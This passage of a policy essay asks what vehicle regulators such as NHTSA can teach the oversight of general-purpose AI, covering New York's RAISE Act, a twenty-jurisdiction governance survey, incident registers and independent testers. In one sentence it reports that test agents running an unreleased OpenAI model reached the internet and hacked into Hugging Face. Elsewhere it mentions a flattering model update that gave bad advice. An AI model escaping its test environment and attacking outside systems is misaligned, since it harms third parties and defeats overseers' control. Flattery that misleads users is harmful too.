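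With some corrections, all five lessons apply to language models. It is less clear how much of this Cummings learned from vehicle regulation. She flew Navy fighters as computers were taking over the controls, and she told Physics Today that during her three years flying F-18s, an average of one person a month died because of problems between humans and machines. She then spent 20 years designing and testing unmanned systems. She might have reached several of the lessons without working at NHTSA, although she saw up close there how commercial AI fails.

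Cummings has at least shown that one person can take knowledge of self-driving cars into new fields. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), she draws on the experience of self-driving cars to argue that governments should build physical test ranges for military AI and not rely on simulation alone.

### Will ordinary regulation still work?

Hadfield has a more radical objection to learning from existing regulators: she expects AI to disrupt the methods of regulation themselves. Before ChatGPT, governments could easily see where AI was in use, because identifiable companies put it into particular products or decisions. A general-purpose model is more like electricity, which governments regulate directly, along with the appliances that run on it. But electricity is well understood, while a few private companies hold much of the knowledge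 about advanced AI models.

AI agents make the problem worse. An agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling goods online might hire people, sign contracts with suppliers and set prices without further instructions. If it then broke a contract, the supplier might not be able to find out whom to sue, and better crash investigators would not help with that.

Yet Hadfield's proposals are closer to vehicle regulation than her account of the problem suggests. She wants developers to register their most advanced models with the government and disclose what they know about them. Commercial buyers would have to check the registration, so the government could stop sales of a dangerous model by suspending its registration. She cites car registration, which gives each car its own identification number, as one precedent. The power to suspend a model's registration also resembles California's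 power over driverless taxi permits, which worked faster than federal recalls. New York's portal for AI developers is a small step towards such a system, although it registers companies rather than models.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is much less exceptional. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and from adopting them, and argue that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical areas. Google, for example, began its driverless car project in 2009, and most Americans still cannot hail a driverless taxi. According to BasisPoint Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, they also believe that AI accidents resemble failures of other technologies and that established safety engineering can deal with them.

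This supports leaving most oversight to sector regulators. Most harm occurs when somebody uses AI for a specific purpose, such as a diagnosis, a loan or a journey, and a regulator who knows that activity is well placed to recognise a bad result. In March 2026, the White House similarly urged Congress to rely on existing regulators with subject expertise and not to create a new rulemaking body for AI, PYMNTS reported. DLA Piper (2026) noted that Congress had not advanced a bill to create such an agency.

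Each sector regulator sees only part of a failure that affects many uses. After OpenAI's flattering update, its model could give bad advice about medication, investments and relationships in the same week. A health regulator would have noticed only the medical cases and had no obvious power over how OpenAI trained the model. Slow adoption is also less reassuring once a product has hundreds of millions of users, because one update can reach all of them within days. Sector regulators may be best placed to recognise harm, but someone still has to deal with a cause that their sectors share.

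### Three kinds of skill

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) found that machine learning raises some safety problems that are specific to one domain and others that cut across domains. A regulator's skills divide in a similar way. A skill depends on the domain if it would be useless for a similar model that did something other than drive. It depends on the technology if it would be useless once engineers replaced the model with hand-written code. Some skills would still be useful in both cases.

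The last column below is a rough judgement from NHTSA's record, since the Transportation Department has not assessed these skills itself.

| Skill | Depends on | How much NHTSA has |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing a crash from skid marks, damage and recorder data | Driving | A lot |
| Choosing traffic scenarios and comparing software with human drivers | Driving | Some |
| Checking whether a model's training and test data resemble real use | Learned models | Little |
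| Deciding which safety evidence still holds after fine-tuning | Learned models | Little |
| Sorting complaints and getting documents from a reluctant company | Neither | A lot |
| Judging whether people can properly supervise an automated system | Neither | Some |

A body overseeing general-purpose AI would benefit most from people who understand learned models, because few other regulators can supply them. NHTSA has few to offer after losing three of the roughly seven members of its automation team in 2025. Ullrich and colleagues argue that safety work on automated driving must become more data-driven, so NHTSA needs this expertise for its own work. If it rebuilt the team to evaluate driving models, it would also train people whose skills would be useful elsewhere.

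The skills that depend on neither are easier to find at NHTSA, but drug and aviation regulators have most of them too.

Judging human supervision may be an exception, because many developers expect a person to check what an AI agent does, much as car makers expect drivers to watch the road. Cummings and her colleagues measured people's brain activity during four hours in a driving simulator and found that it fell on average after about 20 minutes, even though they were doing the driving themselves. Somebody approving an agent's hundredth request of the day may be no more alert. An investigator who had investigated Tesla's Autopilot would know to ask the developer how often people approve a harmful action, and whether warnings make them do so less often. Aviation regulators have studied this problem for longer, but mostly in trained pilots. NHTSA has studied it in ordinary drivers, who are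 more like the people now using AI agents.

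## How capacity could reach a general AI overseer, and at what cost

NHTSA has studied how ordinary drivers supervise automation, but that work helps an overseer of AI agents only if the knowledge reaches it. A sector regulator could oversee general-purpose AI itself, its staff could move to a new AI body, or legislators could copy its procedures into an AI law. A central team of experts could also serve many sector regulators at once, and private organisations could imitate the independent testers that grew up around cars. More of the precedents for these routes come from finance and data protection than from vehicles.

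### A financial regulator takes on frontier AI

On 27 March 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, New York's law on the most capable models. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act gives rulemaking power to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025) reported that state officials said this would build on what the department already had.

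The department could presumably lend the office, DIGIT, its lawyers and its experience of supervising powerful companies, but it still looked outside for someone to lead the work. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported in September that DIGIT's first full-time employee was Marc Gilman, previously head of compliance at an AI security company. The announcement came about six months after Hochul signed the law and three months before it takes effect. DIGIT still opened its registration portal in November as planned. That is reasonably quick, although nobody can say how long an independent office would have taken. A week later, the state attorney general, who shares responsibility for enforcement, announced a separate AI unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

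An existing regulator may also have useful equipment. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states exchange developers' confidential safety reports over a platform that financial regulators already use. These reports can cover unreleased models. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of agents, most of them running an unreleased research model, when the agents reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The platform is a plausible example of capacity that doesn't depend on the domain, because a secure channel works the same way for documents about banks and documents about language models.

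But the department built its capacity by supervising finance, not by regulating narrow AI. New York's choice shows that an existing regulator can house a new AI office. It is much weaker evidence that regulating cars or credit scoring prepares an agency to oversee general-purpose models.

NHTSA could not follow this route without Congress. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, points out that since June 2024 US courts may no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute just because the statute is ambiguous. On questions of great economic and political importance, an agency also needs clear permission from Congress. NHTSA's authority over vehicles therefore probably doesn't cover what a model does outside them.

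### Twenty jurisdictions and their borrowed institutions

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, offer the best evidence on how often governments use existing regulators this way. They studied the EU and 19 countries, none of which hosts a developer of the most capable models, so the United States and China fall outside the sample. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites for rules in four areas:

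- assessing systemic risks
- evaluating models and verifying claims about them
- prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and detecting breaches
- reporting serious incidents

If a full search of one area found nothing, the team recorded the absence as a result. Language models helped extract most of the provisions, a researcher checked each one against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction. The team collected 101 laws, codes, strategies and other documents containing 382 relevant provisions, of which only 85 were binding.

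Twenty-five of the 101 documents govern a single sector. They come from ten of the 20 jurisdictions, and the other ten rely entirely on general AI rules. Financial services have the most sectoral provisions, followed by digital services and criminal law. The remaining sectors are elections, courts, children's safety, health, cybersecurity and competition.

Transport is missing from that list. The researchers counted a document only if it defined a class of general-purpose AI or dealt with risks specific to it, so ordinary rules for driving software would not have qualified. Vehicle regulators in these countries may still have plenty of relevant skill, but the researchers found none using it to govern general-purpose AI. They did find financial regulators doing so in India, Israel, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

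None of the five financial documents is a statute, yet 15 of their 21 provisions come from a body that can enforce them. Schwab and colleagues explain this by the relationship between a supervisor and its licensees. A bank that ignores its regulator's guidance can expect questions about it at their next meeting, and in the Emirates it risks losing its licence. NHTSA can put similar pressure on car makers by threatening a recall, but not on a company whose models never go into a vehicle.

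That is the main limit of governing through sectors. Only four of the 97 sectoral provisions call for evaluating the general-purpose model itself, and none of the four is enforceable. Existing reporting channels also keep their original reporting criteria when they are used for AI. If a financial regulator requires reports of fraud, a model failure that involves no fraud may go unreported, however serious it is. Regulators can fix this if they notice it. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, for example, told firms to use its existing reporting channel when generative AI or a deepfake gives rise to suspicion.

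Schwab and colleagues argue more broadly that governments oversee AI largely through existing institutions. Almost four in five of the 144 public bodies in their data existed before they took on AI. These bodies impose duties mostly on companies already under their authority, such as banks and online platforms, and seldom on model developers. Eleven jurisdictions have created a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings, so the power to order changes to a model usually lies with a different institution from the one that tests it.

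| Jurisdiction | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | An institute for evaluating advanced AI | Any duty to report serious AI incidents |
| United Arab Emirates | A financial supervisor whose guidance banks obey | Any duty to report serious AI incidents |
| United Kingdom | An institute that tests frontier models | A statutory mandate for that institute |
| South Korea | Binding duties on AI developers | A reporting duty outside voluntary financial guidance |

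Canada and the United Arab Emirates each have a body that could receive incident reports now, but nobody is required to send any, and more expertise would not change that.

The researchers rightly present their argument as a hypothesis, because they read legal texts and did not measure whether any of these bodies has the staff or skill to do its job. Governments may also have chosen to regulate the use of AI because they cannot reach the places where companies build it. The survey shows that borrowing institutions is common, but not whether those institutions do the work well.

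### People who move and laws that legislators copy

One new overseer appointed Gilman, a technology lawyer who also teaches compliance at Fordham University. An investigator with years of experience getting documents from car makers might have done parts of that job equally well. One appointment is weak evidence about hiring in general, but it suggests that vehicle investigators compete for such jobs with compliance specialists from the technology industry, who already know the companies and their vocabulary.

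Borrowing between laws is easier to trace than the movement of people. When Hochul approved the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments brought it closer to California's law on frontier models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so New York was borrowing from another AI statute only a few months old. The RAISE Act's 72-hour deadline for incident reports matches the one for data breaches in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and Brazil's courts use the same period for incidents involving their own generative AI. The match proves little, but data protection law is a more likely model than NHTSA's five-day deadline.

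A country that copies another's law does not also gain the political support or institutions behind the original. Chile's government put forward a bill modelled closely on the EU's AI Act. Academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings, according to an expert Schwab's team consulted, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not backed it.

Legislators also change what they copy. Both the EU and South Korea use the amount of computation in a model's training to decide which developers have extra duties, but the EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations and South Korea's is 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore presumed to pose a systemic risk in the EU but falls outside the South Korean category. Legislators would face a similar choice if they copied NHTSA's rule that companies must report any crash that happens within 30 seconds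 of the software being active. Thirty seconds makes sense for a car, but an AI agent might change a setting that causes a failure three days later.

### Shared experts for many regulators

In March 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a way to combine sector regulators with general expertise. Its telecommunications agency, the NTIA, had asked the public how to hold AI companies accountable and received more than 1,400 comments. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) describes accountability as a chain of three steps that achieves little if any one is missing: companies disclose information about their systems, independent evaluators use it to test the companies' claims, and regulators, courts or customers act on the results.

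The report recommends that individual sectors develop their own forms of accountability, supported by "horizontal capacity" elsewhere in government. The central staff providing this support could work in an existing agency or a new one. They would set common baseline requirements, keep registers of high-risk AI systems, harmful incidents and audits, and represent other agencies' needs when standards for auditors are being written.

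Suppose a car maker and a hospital supplier both fine-tune the same general-purpose model, and in both products it begins to ignore unusual but important information. NHTSA would see a few odd crashes, and a health regulator would see a few missed diagnoses. Neither would have much reason to suspect the model. A central register of incidents that recorded the underlying model could reveal the connection within weeks. Schwab and colleagues found no body with that task in any of the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Such a register may be the most promising way for vehicle regulation to contribute, because NHTSA's crash data would help to oversee general-purpose AI without any of its engineers changing jobs.

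Goodman also looked for lessons in other fields, with sections on financial assurance, human rights and environmental assessments, food and drug regulation, and cybersecurity and privacy, but none on vehicle safety. So a central team designed along these lines could have drawn on several mature regimes without borrowing anything from NHTSA.

The US government has since adopted only parts of the plan. President Trump revoked the previous administration's main order on AI on his first day back in office. According to ML Strategies, his AI Action Plan called for a centre to share intelligence about AI-related threats across critical infrastructure sectors, with links to the government's AI testing body (now CAISI). The centre would help a power company learn of an attack on a water company, but it is much narrower than a register of everything that goes wrong. The White House has also urged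 Congress to rely on existing regulators, as the Commerce Department proposed. But the Department's idea also requires a well-staffed central team, and CAISI is too small and unsettled to advise dozens of agencies.

Britain has come closer. In February 2024 its government promised £10 million to help regulators build AI expertise, and its AI Security Institute has become a leading tester of frontier models, though companies choose which models to submit. All twelve binding British provisions in the twenty-jurisdiction survey come from two sectoral laws, on online safety and on crime, and none applies to the developer of a general-purpose model. If the institute found a serious fault, a sector regulator could act only against a company it already supervised.

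### Testers outside government

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a private American organization, crash-tests cars and publishes the results as ratings. *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium* (Frazier, 2023) proposes a similar body for AI. Frazier argues that AI developers know far more about their models than any regulator does, and that a new agency would write poor rules until that gap was closed.

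Insurers founded the institute in 1959, after academic research on crash injuries had led car makers to fit safer door latches voluntarily. It has since revised its frontal crash tests as manufacturers learned to pass the old ones. It also checks companies' claims. When car makers advertised their 1972 models as safer, the institute tested them and found that they cost more to repair than their predecessors. Frazier thinks it can risk annoying both industry and government because insurers fund it and the public has come to trust it.

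He acknowledges that crashes are immediate and visible, while some harms from AI could take years to develop. A crash rating influences buyers because they will be sitting in the car, and ratings might similarly steer people away from a chatbot that gives bad medical advice. But they would do much less to steer people away from a model that helps a stranger make a weapon, since a customer loses nothing by choosing it.

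Funding is also a problem. Motor insurers lose money when cars crash, so they have a reason to fund honest tests. Frazier suggests that AI insurers might one day do the same. Otherwise, the largest developers could pay into a trust, or the consortium could receive public money outside the annual budget process, as the US consumer finance regulator does. The trust would be the quickest to set up but the hardest to defend, because its founders would be the companies being tested.

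Part of this system already exists. METR and Apollo Research, two independent organisations, test frontier models before release. METR also has a contract to help the EU's AI Office with methods for assessing the risk that people lose control of an AI system. Schwab and colleagues report that developers give such testers uneven access and often allow them days rather than weeks. The Insurance Institute can avoid that problem by buying a car, but an AI tester needs the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it.

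The institute is an excellent model, but it is weak evidence that regulating narrow AI builds capacity. It was founded seven years before the 1966 Act, it developed its methods on steel and glass rather than AI, and private companies fund it.

### What relying on narrow regulation costs

NHTSA can keep using a procedure that an AI office copies, but it loses any staff the office hires. NHTSA had about four automation specialists left after the 2025 cuts, so an AI office that recruited two of them would have halved the team. Frazier warned that the few experts who could evaluate advanced models also have strong financial reasons to join the companies that make them.

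A larger danger is that narrow rules become a reason not to write general ones. In *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025) argue that existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety already cover most harm from AI. They want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies design and train models. Their centre discloses that it has received money from companies on both sides of such questions. If Congress took this advice without creating a federal overseer, NHTSA would continue to regulate cars, but the state laws that now govern frontier models would largely disappear.

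Narrow rules need not crowd out general ones. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observes that governments often add rules for frontier AI on top of sectoral ones, which leaves sector regulators free to concentrate on what they know best. The EU does this, but in Australia all the binding provisions in the survey are sectoral. It is hard to tell whether sectoral rules make general ones less likely or governments that dislike general rules prefer sectoral ones. A Canadian expert told Schwab's team that the preference for sectoral rules there came from a wish to commercialise AI, which points to the second explanation.

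Regulators can also come to depend on the companies they oversee. The AI Now Institute cites an estimate that applicants' fees pay for 65 percent of the US Food and Drug Administration's work. The agency negotiates these fees with industry every five years and reports to companies on how it spent them and whether it met its deadlines. NHTSA has instead repeatedly relied on manufacturers' data and explanations. An underfunded AI office might find negotiated fees attractive, but a compulsory levy would be safer, provided the companies paying it had no say in how the office used the money.

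Vehicle regulators' habits may be the most dangerous thing a general AI overseer could inherit from them. Vehicle regulators can tolerate some learning from accidents because one crash kills few people and later cars can be fixed. Fruits and colleagues recommend similar patience for AI and cite commercial spaceflight as a success. In 2004 Congress barred safety rules for such flights until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred, while aviation officials continued to license launches and investigate accidents. Waiting gave officials evidence for better rules.

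The comparison with space tourism is weak for the worst risks of general-purpose AI. Space tourists receive written warnings and accept the danger, and an accident kills those on board. The victims of an AI-assisted biological attack would not have consented to the risk, and the first serious incident could be the catastrophe that regulation was meant to prevent.

Many governments are already inclined to wait. Of the 127 prohibitions in the survey, 90 concern how people use AI and only 24 concern what a system can do. A regulator can test for a dangerous capability before release, but it can usually enforce a ban on misuse only after the misuse occurs. None of the twenty jurisdictions requires reporting of near misses. In 2026, NHTSA declined to create such a requirement for automated cars, so an AI overseer that copied its reporting rules would have the same gap.

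NHTSA's record is better than this suggests, since it acted on Avride's minor crashes before anyone was badly hurt. A general AI overseer should also act on minor incidents, but it should not assume that they will always precede serious failures.

### The price of delay

Frazier and Adam Thierer argue in R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* that regulation can kill people by delaying driverless cars. In 2017 Congress considered the SELF DRIVE Act and the AV START Act, which would have created a federal framework for automated vehicles and overridden some state rules. Neither passed. More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. Frazier and Thierer do not blame all those deaths on the bills' opponents, but they think an earlier spread of driverless cars would have saved many lives. They see the same mistake in the more than 1,500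 AI proposals they count as pending across the country.

They are right that delay has victims whom nobody can name, and Waymo's record on injuries makes the argument stronger than it was in 2017. But the number of lives at stake between 2018 and 2024 was probably small. Suppose the bills had added ten times Waymo's entire driverless mileage up to June 2026, or 2.7 billion miles, and that the extra cars had killed nobody. At the national rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, they would have prevented:

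2.7 billion × (1.2 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 32 deaths

To prevent even 1 percent of the 278,000 deaths, driverless cars would have needed to drive more than 800 times Waymo's total distance. No law could have produced that many working cars in seven years. The argument is stronger when applied to the future, because a fleet that starts growing earlier could be much larger by the 2030s.

Frazier and Thierer also quote safety advocates who opposed the bills. The advocates feared that overriding state rules "would undermine critical state and local responsibilities", and warned that the public would become "crash test dummies". Frazier and Thierer call such objections rubbish, because the bills would have overridden state rules only on the design, construction and performance of vehicles, and left road safety to the states. But the advocates' worry now looks reasonable. California used its permits to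 take Cruise's cars off the road in 2023 and Waymo's off the freeways in 2026, both times acting faster than NHTSA. Under the bills, a company could have argued that a permit that depends on how the software drives is a rule about performance. Passing the bills in 2017, before Waymo's later safety data existed, would also have meant trusting every developer, including Cruise.

Fruits and colleagues give the clearest example of harmful delay. In January 2018, General Motors asked NHTSA to exempt a self-driving car from standards written for human drivers. NHTSA took 15 months just to ask for public comments, and General Motors withdrew the request in 2020 without an answer. Even a late refusal would have been more useful to the company, because it could have learned what to change.

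That delay came from requiring permission before deployment. NHTSA's crash reporting order has not kept any cars off the road while the agency reviews reports. Most of the new American state laws on frontier AI also require developers to publish, register and report, but not to wait for approval. The delay argument is therefore weak against these laws, though it would apply strongly to any future licensing system whose staff could not keep up with applications.
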